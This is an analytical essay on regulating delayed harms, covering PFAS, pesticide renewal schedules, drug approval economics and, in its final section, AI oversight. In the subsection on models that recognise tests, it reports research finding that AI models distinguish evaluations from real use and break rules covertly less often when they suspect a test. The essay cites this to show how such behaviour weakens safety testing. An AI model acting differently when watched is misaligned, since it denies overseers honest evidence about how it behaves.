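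American refiners began adding MTBE to petrol in 1979 to make up for some of the lead they were removing. They later used much more of it, because it contains oxygen and helps petrol burn more completely. But MTBE dissolves easily in water, hardly sticks to soil and breaks down slowly, so it travels further than the rest of the petrol when an underground tank leaks. A few dozen micrograms per litre can make water taste of turpentine. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied about half of its drinking water, and the state later banned MTBE. Anyone who had looked up how well MTBE dissolves, and knew how often tanks leak, could have predicted the problem. Even so, MTBE was probably a much better additive than lead.

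Bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in hard plastics, till receipts and the linings of food cans, can mimic oestrogen. As customers and governments turned against it, manufacturers replaced it in many receipts with bisphenol S (BPS), which has a very similar structure. They could then call the paper "BPA-free". In a 2015 review, Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden found that BPS was about as hormonally active as BPA, and in 2023 the EU listed BPS as a substance of very high concern. This substitution was harder to excuse than the use of MTBE, because the two molecules were so alike that there was an obvious reason to test BPS first.

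### The European PFAS restriction

Regulators can prevent swaps like this by restricting similar chemicals as a group. In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed that the EU restrict PFAS this way. PFAS are more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals with very stable carbon–fluorine bonds, and they repel water and grease in products such as raincoats and food packaging.

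Researchers have linked some PFAS to cancer and other illnesses, but the EU proposes to restrict the whole group because they persist in the environment. According to Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026), the proposal leaves out the few subgroups that degrade fully but includes fluoropolymers, the plastics in non-stick coatings. The EU's risk assessment committee acknowledged little evidence that fluoropolymers are toxic or build up in living things, but said that making and disposing of them releases other PFAS.

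On 19 November 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on restricting PFAS. The committee supports a ban, with exemptions for uses where the costs to society would exceed the benefits (Greenberg Traurig, *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH*, 2026). The agency's risk committee had preferred a full ban (Linklaters, *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*, 2026). The risk committee estimated that a comprehensive restriction could cut emissions by about 96% over 30 years (Mondaq, *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH*, 2026).

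Before the ban can become law, the European Commission has to draft it and member states have to vote on it. Companies would normally have 18 months to comply, but some uses would get 6.5 or 13.5 years. Eight sectors that the committee did not assess in detail, including printing and military uses, would be temporarily exempt from the whole ban.

Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) expects the text of the EU's PFAS restriction in early 2027. But National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026) expected the final regulation only in 2029 or 2030, so the longer exemptions could run until about 2043. Industrial production of PFAS began in the 1940s, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). The restriction could therefore take full effect about a century after production began,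 which would make it precautionary only about harms that nobody has found yet.

The auditors also found that a third of member states do nothing to check compliance with existing PFAS restrictions. Most PFAS have never been registered, so the EU knows little about their dangers, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Chemikalien* (2026). REACH does not require companies to register polymers or quantities below a tonne a year, so its "no data, no market" rule has large gaps.

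Nobody has a good estimate of what the proposed EU restriction on PFAS would cost or save. Countries that support it cite a Commission estimate that stopping PFAS pollution at its source would save €110 billion by 2040, while drug companies warn that they will move production abroad unless medicines get lasting exemptions. The EU chemicals agency's socio-economic committee said it lacked the information to weigh the costs and benefits of extra controls on exempt uses, according to ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026).

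### How often are the warnings right?

The main historical argument for acting sooner comes from the European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports. The 2001 report has 14 case studies, including asbestos, CFCs and DES. The 2013 report adds others, such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning in Minamata, Japan. In many of these cases, somebody gave a credible warning years before governments acted.

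The agency chose the 2001 cases from well-known hazards whose effects were no longer in serious doubt. Many of the writers had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, had helped discover the ozone hole. The editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but found none of the suggestions suitable.

The reports therefore show convincingly that governments ignored correct warnings, but they can't show how often warnings are correct. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings and 50 are correct. A study of those 50 cases will find an early warning in every one, but a government that acted on all 1,000 would also restrict 950 harmless products.

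The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap and included a review of false alarms in the 2013 report. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk was not real.

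| Verdict | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Acid rain | about a third |
| Still uncertain | Mobile phones | about a third |
| Not a false alarm for another reason, such as that regulators never acted | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism | most of the rest |
| False alarm | Saccharin | 4 |

The other three false alarms were American restrictions on irradiated food, extra planting of maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that never returned on a large scale, and the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu. Only the saccharin and irradiated food cases involved restricting a product. Saccharin had to carry a cancer warning in the United States.

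The swine flu vaccination campaign was a precaution that exposed people to a new risk. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

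The 88 cases don't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. The cases are a list of complaints, mostly from a few books, and not a sample of precautionary rules, so four false alarms in 88 is not an error rate. The total could also exceed 30 if the uncertain third turn out to be harmless. Their test for a false alarm is especially hard to meet when a product is suspected of delayed harm, since clearing it would take decades of reassuring evidence. The review is more useful as a check on the critics, because about a third of the cases they called overreactions were responses to real dangers.

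### The cost of caution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He thought that forbidding anything not yet proven safe amounts to demanding trial without error. New products also create wealth, which pays for hospitals and clean water, so blocking them can indirectly cause deaths. This is a good argument when mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them, but it works badly for asbestos cancers, which are slow to appear and irreversible.

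The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle cannot guide decisions, because every choice carries some risk. If a government bans a pesticide, farmers may switch to a worse one or food may become more expensive, so the principle would forbid both the ban and the pesticide. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they focus on one danger at a time. He accepted the weak versions, and his objection hardly applies to the Commission's guidance, under which officials should compare the costs of acting and not acting.

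The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to precaution to vested interests and to scientists who demand very strong evidence. That may describe some opponents, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's argument. A better reply, which Garnett and Parsons report, is that regulation can stimulate innovation, which makes a restriction cheaper than it first appears.

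Drug regulation provides some of the best evidence on cost. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year in the United States had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments. He used earlier trends to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He also found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly ineffective ones, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But drug research also became less productive in Britain, though less sharply, so the law probably explains only part of the fall.

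Critics use the term "drug lag" for the wait for drugs that patients elsewhere can already get. If a drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, a two-year delay leads to 10,000 preventable deaths. Nobody can identify most of those people, but everyone could see the harm thalidomide had done, so regulators have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

How cautious they should be depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat modelled the choice as a balance between two errors. In simplified form, the expected cost is

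P(drug is useless) × α × C₁ + P(drug works) × β × C₂

Here α is the chance of approving a useless drug and C₁ is the harm from its side effects, while β is the chance of rejecting a drug that works and C₂ is the harm from leaving the disease untreated. In a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β. The usual limit for α is 2.5%. The model's best value for α was about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which many men live with for years.

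C₁ doesn't include a side effect that nobody will discover for twenty years, but similar reasoning applies to it. Most people with pancreatic cancer would not live long enough to suffer from such an effect, whereas a daughter exposed to DES before birth had a lifetime in which it could appear.

### When is it worth waiting?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has a value of its own if a decision is irreversible and better information is expected. An ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits omits that value.

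Suppose a new chemical would bring £100 million in benefits, including £20 million in the first five years. Releasing it has a 20% chance of causing £300 million of permanent damage, and a five-year study could establish whether it would. The table shows the net result in millions of pounds.

| Decision | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 100 | −200 | 40 |
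| Wait five years, learn the answer, sell only if harmless | 80 | 0 | 64 |
| Wait five years, learn nothing, then sell | 80 | −220 | 20 |

Selling now gains £40 million on average, but waiting for the study gains £64 million. With these costs and benefits, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 9%. The option value is the £44 million difference between learning the answer and learning nothing.

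If the company could undo the damage by withdrawing the product after five years and spending £30 million on a clean-up, selling now would gain £78 million on average, more than waiting would. Precaution therefore makes much more sense for a chemical that stays in groundwater for a century than for one that breaks down in a week.

If a harm takes thirty years to appear and the study lasts only five, waiting costs £20 million and provides no information about the harm, as in the last row of the table. A temporary ban is useful if researchers can get an answer before the harm itself would appear, for example from a lifetime study of mice or from a calculation like the one that revealed the danger of CFCs in 1974.

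Waiting can be irreversible too. A patient with pancreatic cancer who dies during a five-year study can't take the drug afterwards.

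## Do approvals that expire catch late harms?

A government can approve a product for a fixed number of years and then review it, instead of keeping it off the market until the evidence arrives. The manufacturer then has to keep supplying evidence, which nobody required of the Ethyl company after the 1926 report on leaded petrol. The EU's first review of old pesticides removed about 750 of them, mostly because nobody had supplied complete data. Only about 70 were removed because they failed the safety assessment. A renewal review also can't find cases of a harm that takes longer to appear than the product has been on sale.

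### Four kinds of time limit

The EU first approves the active substance in a pesticide for up to ten years, according to the European Parliament's summary of the 2009 regulation. Renewals normally last up to fifteen years. The United States registers pesticides with no end date, but the EPA must review each one every fifteen years. An EU medicine gets a five-year authorisation, which usually becomes permanent after one renewal. When a company needs permission to use a substance listed under REACH, the European Commission decides case by case how long the permission lasts, often four, seven or twelve years.

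| Approval | Who supplies new evidence | If the review is late |
|---|---|---|
| EU pesticide substance | The manufacturer, which must apply for renewal | The Commission extends the approval, unless the manufacturer caused the delay |
| US pesticide | The manufacturer, if the EPA orders new data | The pesticide stays on sale |
| EU medicine | The company, at least nine months before expiry | The authorisation stays valid |
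| REACH authorisation | The holder, at least 18 months before the period ends | The authorisation stays valid if the holder reported on time |

In all four schemes, the product stays on sale if the regulator is late. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) states this rule for American pesticides, and Abreu Advogados' *New rules on the validity of marketing authorisations for medicinal products* describes it for medicines. The rule is fair to manufacturers, who would otherwise lose a product because an agency was short of staff, but it makes the expiry date much weaker than it sounds. Dalrymple and colleagues' rule for AI is stricter, since a late verification would take the system out of normal use.

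The Commission has extended some pesticide approvals several times. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that it may not do so automatically and must check whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay.

Reviews under REACH are the least likely of the four to uncover an unexpected harm. A substance needs authorisation because regulators already know it is hazardous, so the holder mainly has to show that there is still no suitable alternative.

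### The first European pesticide review

In 1993 the EU began reviewing all of the roughly 1,000 active substances already on sale in its member states. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) finished its part in 2008, and EUbusiness reported the results.

| Result | Share of substances |
|---|---|
| Passed the safety assessment | 26% (about 250) |
| Removed because the dossier was missing, incomplete or withdrawn | 67% |
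| Removed because the assessment did not show safe use | 7% (about 70) |

Karabelas, Plakas and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of European legislation on marketed pesticides*, give a similar picture, with 704 substances withdrawn out of 889.

The 67% that were withdrawn can't be counted as hazards that the review caught. A manufacturer with an old pesticide and few customers would not pay for a full set of new studies, however safe the product was. Others may have withdrawn because they expected to fail, and nobody can tell how many. Among the roughly 320 substances that either passed or failed on safety, about 22% failed, which is still a high share for products that farmers had used for years.

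The review also took about fifteen years, longer than the ten-year approvals it led to, and it passed at least one pesticide that the EU later judged unsafe.

### Chlorpyrifos

The EU approved the insecticide chlorpyrifos for ten years from July 2006. In 2011, researchers at Columbia University reported on New York children whose umbilical cord blood they had tested for the insecticide at birth. At age seven, the children with more of it in their cord blood had lower IQs and worse working memory. As with leaded petrol, no doctor could have noticed this difference by examining a single child.

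Some of the evidence against the pesticide chlorpyrifos was older than its EU approval. In 2018 Axel Mie and colleagues re-examined a rat study that a manufacturer had sponsored in the 1990s, and found signs of harm to the developing brain that the original report had not acknowledged. In 2019 EFSA concluded that it could not set any safe level of exposure, because of the effects on the brain and possible DNA damage. The EU let the approval lapse in January 2020.

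The EU's approval of chlorpyrifos was due to expire in June 2016, but extensions kept the pesticide on sale for another three and a half years. Because the approval had an expiry date, regulators still had to decide whether to renew it. In the United States, where registrations don't expire, two environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 2007 to end the use of chlorpyrifos on food, and the dispute was still in the courts in 2023. This is only one pesticide, but it suggests that a deadline helps even when the regulator misses it.

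### The American backlog

The EPA was supposed to finish reviewing 726 groups of older pesticides by 1 October 2022, but Congress gave it four more years (EPA, 2023). By then the number had grown to about 800, and National Law Review's *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (2026) reports that the agency had completed few of them and would need another extension.

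The EPA finished its review of 4-CPA, a chemical that keeps the roots of mung bean sprouts short, three days before the 2026 deadline. Growers use it only indoors, and the EPA found no risks of concern. The agency probably finished on time because there was so little to assess. By contrast, the weedkiller glyphosate, the subject of thousands of lawsuits over cancer, was still under review in August 2026, according to EPA's *Agriculture News and Alerts* (2026). When every pesticide has the same deadline, the agency can therefore meet it for the pesticides that least need a prompt decision and miss it for others.

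The EPA may have reviewed a pesticide even if it hasn't made a final decision, because it often issues an interim decision while it works on endangered species or hormonal effects. It blames the delays on the complexity of this work, late data from manufacturers and a lack of money and staff. EPA's *FY25 PRIA Annual Report* (2026) says the agency needs $166 million a year from Congress to meet its deadlines. Congress provided about $138 million in 2025.

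The proposed 2026 Farm Bill would move the deadline to October 2031. The House of Representatives passed its version in April, but according to National Law Review in October, it was unclear whether the extension had enough support in Congress. The argument for the extension is that the EPA can't finish the reviews sooner. The Center for Biological Diversity (2026) and other groups accept that most of the reviews need more time, but object to giving every dangerous pesticide five more years. They want Congress to extend the deadline one year at a time, provided the EPA makes progress on the most dangerous pesticides and completes at least 100 reviews a year. At that pace, 800 reviews would take eight years, so the order in which the EPA reviews the pesticides matters more than the final date.

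A scheduled review can also give regulators a reason to delay acting on new evidence. In a court filing, the campaign group EWG (2026) argues that the EPA has left a petition unanswered for seven years by deferring it to registration review.

### Should approvals expire at all?

EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to end routine renewals for medicines. Authorisations will be valid indefinitely by default, and companies will have to renew them only if there is a safety concern, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Final adoption was expected in autumn 2026, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *EU Council Publishes Final 2026 Pharma Package* (2026), and EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives 2028 as the year the new rules start to apply.

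Patients probably lose little from this. Companies already have to send regulators regular safety reports, and regulators can withdraw a drug at any time. The renewal also usually happened only once, so it could miss harms that appeared later. Five years after doctors began giving DES to pregnant women, the first peak in their daughters' cancers was still about fifteen years away. A five-year review might have helped more with rofecoxib. It would have been due four months before Merck withdrew the drug, and a reviewer who pooled the existing trials could have found the heart risk.

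The case for keeping renewals is stronger for pesticides, because people who swallow traces of one in their food don't know which one it was and can't report a side effect. In December 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed unlimited approval for all but the most hazardous substances, with reassessment only on scientific grounds. It argued that regulators could then concentrate on the riskiest products, and that administrative costs would fall by 25–35% (Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* (2026)). Manufacturers complain that getting a substance approved takes seven to nine years in the EU and only two or three in Canada, as BNT's *Иска ли Европа да намали употребата на пестициди на своя територия?* reports. Fewer renewals could free staff to assess new substances sooner.

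Member states agreed on a narrower version in September 2026. Only low-risk substances would get approval with no time limit, and the rest would get up to 15 years at first and up to 25 on renewal. To compensate, EFSA would regularly check the scientific literature and monitoring data, according to Infobae's *Los Veintisiete acuerdan endurecer los límites de pesticidas peligrosos en alimentos importados* (2026). The European Parliament has postponed its vote until 2027, so the existing limits still apply.

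The Parliament's lead negotiator, Herbert Dorfmann, argues that "unlimited" doesn't mean "unconditional", since authorities could withdraw an approval whenever new evidence revealed a risk. But 52 medical and scientific societies want the law suspended pending an independent assessment (Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026)). The campaign group PAN Europe objects to losing the regular reviews that take in new science (*‘Food and feed safety omnibus’ threatens EU pesticide rules* (2026)). Germany's national academy of sciences also has doubts about unlimited approvals, and it criticises a further plan, backed by member states, to give shops and farmers three years instead of eighteen months to use up withdrawn pesticides (Rhein-Zeitung's *Landwirtschaft*).

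Dorfmann is right about the legal powers, but somebody has to produce the new evidence, and a renewal requires the manufacturer to pay for tests that meet current standards. Without a renewal, regulators depend on whatever independent researchers choose to study, and a literature search doesn't help if nobody has studied the pesticide. The Commission is right that reviewing every substance on the same schedule wastes effort, as 4-CPA shows. Unlimited approval therefore seems reasonable for low-risk substances, but 25 years is a long time to wait for new tests on the others.

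Registrations under REACH never expire, but in 2025 the Commission discussed limiting them to ten years. The limit would have made companies replace outdated safety data, but also pay to renew the registrations of thousands of chemicals about which nothing new was known. In April 2026 the Commission dropped its plans for a comprehensive revision of REACH, according to National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026). El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) reports that the Commission's own scrutiny board had given a negative opinion on the impact assessment, and that the problem of keeping substance information up to date remains unsolved.

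### A product that takes twenty years to cause harm

Renewals would not have helped much with the drug imagined earlier, which a million new people start taking each year. Suppose one user in 1,000 falls seriously ill, exactly 20 years after starting, and the manufacturer has to renew the drug's approval every five years. Reviewers would find no cases at years 5, 10 and 15, and even monthly reviews would find none before year 20, because nobody would be ill yet. By then, 20 million people would have started the drug, and about 20,000 of them would fall seriously ill even if sales stopped that day.

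The interval between reviews matters more once people start falling ill. If the illness is common, perhaps nobody will connect it to the product until a scheduled review, and the review at year 20 comes too early for reviewers to find a pattern. The table assumes that reviewers find the harm at the next review and that sales stop at once.

| Length of approvals | First review with enough cases to find | People eventually harmed |
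|---|---|---|
| 5 years each time | Year 25 | 25,000 |
| 10 years, then 15 (current EU pesticide limits) | Year 25 | 25,000 |
| 15 years, then 25 (member states' proposal) | Year 40 | 40,000 |

This is the worst case for long approvals, since regulators can act between reviews and EFSA's literature checks might find the harm earlier.

Regulators could also require the manufacturer to supply new long-term data at each renewal. A study that followed users would still find nothing at year 15. But in practice some people fall ill sooner than others. If 5% of the cases appeared within ten years, about 50 of the first million users would be ill by year 11. Doctors might recognise a signature disease then, when about 11,000 people would be harmed instead of 20,000.

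An animal study can reveal the harm sooner. Suppose the manufacturer must complete a lifetime study of mice before the first renewal, and the study has an even chance of revealing the harm. If it does, sales stop at year 5 and 5,000 people are harmed. Otherwise 20,000 are harmed, so the average is 12,500. Doing the same study before launch would lower the average to 10,000 but delay the product by about three years.

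Another option is to limit how many people are exposed early on. The next table shows the effect of capping new users at 100,000 a year if sales stop at year 20.

| Duration of cap | Users by year 20 | People eventually harmed | People who go without the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20 million | 20,000 | none |
| First 5 years | 15.5 million | 15,500 | 4.5 million |
| All 20 years | 2 million | 2,000 | 18 million |

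A cap that ends at the first renewal prevents less than a quarter of the harm, because the regulator would lift it fifteen years before anyone could fall ill. A cap that lasts the full 20 years prevents 90% of the harm. At that point, early users would start to fall ill at a rate of about 100 a year, enough for doctors to notice a signature disease.

But 18 million people would have gone without the product. If it prevents a serious illness in one user in 500, the cap allows 36,000 illnesses while preventing 18,000. Nobody knows at launch whether the product is dangerous. If there is only a 10% chance that it is, the cap prevents 1,800 illnesses on average, so the cap is worth having only if the product would prevent fewer than one equally serious illness per 10,000 users.

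The cap does less harm if the people who benefit most get the product first. A new epilepsy drug could go first to patients whose seizures no other drug controls. Most of those left waiting would then have another treatment.

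## How do AI systems differ from drugs and chemicals?

Doctors today prescribe the same thalidomide molecule that Grünenthal made in 1954, whereas an AI model may change several times in a year, and its developer may replace it before anyone can finish a long study of its effects. A model can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. These differences make delayed harms harder to find. But AI companies can keep far better records of how people use their products than anyone kept of who took DES.

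### Would drug-style approval work?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The regulator's power to refuse approval improves the testing, because companies test more than they otherwise would and try to keep the regulator's trust, knowing they will need approval for their next product.

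Drug regulators can do this because they know what the product is, who makes it and whether trials are taking place. They also know most of the dangers to look for, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that these conditions hold for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Customers can retrain a model or build it into other software, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product that needs its own approval. A dangerous model can also do harm before its release if someone steals it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused.

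They see two main obstacles: testing rules would be hard to enforce, and there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. In "red teaming", testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, but they can only try what they have thought of. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. The scientists who tested CFCs on guinea pigs also had this problem, because they did not think to check for damage to the ozone layer.

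Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few companies may be able to afford it, and the owners of data centres could notice the largest training runs. The FDA's powers grew slowly. A 1906 law let the government act against bad drugs only once they were on sale, and premarket review came three decades later. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting rules and learn from them, though Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this is risky if the first disaster is irreversible.

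The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, but recommends borrowing some of the FDA's methods, which it argues fit specific applications best. A tool that reads X-rays has a defined job, so a regulator can check how often it misses a tumour. Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with the general model behind such a tool, so the institute suggests looking to financial regulation for those models instead. It also credits the FDA with making companies find out how their drugs work, and thinks AI companies would document their systems better if they needed approval.

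The institute's best suggestion for delayed harms is to test AI products for effectiveness as well as safety. If an AI tutor taught children nothing, a regulator could reject it without waiting to learn how else it affected them. Doctors could likewise have stopped prescribing DES after Dieckmann's trial found no benefit.

Merlin Stein, who co-wrote a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute on FDA-style oversight of AI, wants to require developers to prove their models are safe. But he told Hendrix (2023), in *An FDA for AI?*, that the FDA's approach mainly suits risks that clinical trials can clearly reveal. This is a big limitation, since no premarket test revealed any of the five historical harms in time.

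### What does the US government's vetting require?

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, places no legal requirements on AI companies and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

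The government finalised the details of its voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The details were still secret in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. A separate federal centre already tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the centre's focus as national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither programme seems designed to find harms to users that develop slowly.

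The government has put much more pressure on companies than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut both models down. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to security concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request.

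The libertarian Cato Institute calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". Cato also opposes FDA-style approval, but argues that the FDA at least has to follow an established process and give technical reasons, whereas AI companies have no public standard to meet and no way to appeal. In June, one of its analysts had called the order "a step in the right direction" but warned that it gave the NSA's director too much discretion (CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*).

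The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar complaint from the left. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but says Congress should write the rules and courts should review each decision. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit that Congress had not authorised. That may be right, but the export controls kept Anthropic's models off the market without a mandatory permit.

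The objection to secrecy is strong. Publishing a hacking benchmark might help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol at least published the limits of its study.

### A product that changes after testing

A developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools. Suppose a regulator approves a chatbot that answers questions about pensions, and the provider later lets it move customers' money. The model may be unchanged, but a mistake that used to produce a wrong answer can now empty someone's account.

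Changes to an AI system also make it harder to combine evidence. Reports from thousands of patients are useful because the patients all took the same drug. If a chatbot has had six versions in a year, six similar complaints might concern the same fault or six different ones. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA partly addresses this problem by approving a plan for future changes in advance, which works for changes the manufacturer can foresee.

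Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further, arguing that passing a test shows nothing about how a neural network will handle any other case. He compares the network to a calculator that looks up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if 120 sums come out right, the next could be wrong, because nobody has a theory of how the table works.

Worden's argument is too pessimistic. If the 120 sums are a random sample of the ones people ask for, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 2.5% without needing a theory. Drug trials work the same way for drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. Worden's argument is much stronger when the questions change after the test, or when someone looks for the sums that fail.

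### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models can often distinguish a test from real use, whereas a drug can't distinguish a clinical trial from ordinary treatment. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. That autumn Anthropic reported that, in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested.

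A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models were less likely to break rules covertly when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

This weakens the evidence from a clean test. Suppose a model fails with probability p in real use, recognises a share r of its tests, and never fails in a test that it recognises. Each test then reveals a failure with probability p(1−r), so after n clean tests the rule of three gives an upper bound of

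p ≈ 3 / [n(1−r)]

If the model recognises none of 3,000 tests, the bound is one in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of them, the bound rises to one in 100, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound.

Environmental regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so asking the developer might not reveal it.

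### Identical copies and better records

Drugs affect people differently, so the injuries they cause are usually scattered, but copies of an AI model share the same faults. Suppose a million copies of a bookkeeping system can't handle a new type of invoice that the tax office will introduce next year. None will fail until then, and all of them may fail on the same day. Testing 3,000 copies on this year's invoices would be no better than testing one.

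On the other hand, a developer that runs all the copies of a model itself can correct them within hours. It can't do that if it has published the model for anyone to download. Downloaded copies, like CFCs already in the air, stay in circulation after the developer stops releasing the model.

AI's clearest advantage over drugs and chemicals is that its use can be recorded. A company that runs a chatbot can keep every conversation, whereas Brazil couldn't trace where its thalidomide tablets went. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

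Records of conversations with an AI system don't show what happened to the user five years later. To learn that, researchers would have to link the records to data on people's health, work or education, which raises privacy problems. Companies also delete old records, and they have none for models that people run on their own computers.

### Are models replaced too quickly to study?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the lead on its index of AI capabilities changed hands about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change hands about seven times during a one-year study and about 31 times in 4.2 years, the median delay before the FDA took safety action on the drugs in the Yale study.

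An AI model can remain in use after a more capable one is released, and its successor may behave in many of the same ways. Old results therefore still have some value, but a developer can always argue that they concern an outdated model. Asbestos companies made the same argument about evidence from dustier factories.

Speed is also an argument against premarket approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* was written after a White House adviser suggested releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe". It argues that delaying a general-purpose model could hold back the whole economy, and contrasts the 10–15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10–15 months a typical model lasts.

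Most of the 10–15 years it takes to develop a drug go into research and trials, not waiting for the regulator, so it is misleading to compare that period with the 10–15 months an AI model lasts. A 30-day review would take up 7–10% of the model's life, and people could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they would lose only the improvement. But the objection that review takes too long would be very strong against a required year of testing, since the model would be nearly obsolete by the time it went on sale.

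Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying a type of use instead of a particular model. For example, doctors may rely on AI to read scans for decades, even if the software changes every year.

### What is the evidence for delayed AI harms?

Some of the best evidence of delayed harm from AI concerns loss of skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

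The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so some other change at the clinics may have caused the decline. It also can't show whether the doctors would regain the skill with practice. The researchers could measure the decline only because the clinics still did some examinations without AI. If every examination used AI, nobody would notice the loss until the software failed.

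Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on an exam they took without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The randomised design makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect, though the experiment covered only a few lessons.

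The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

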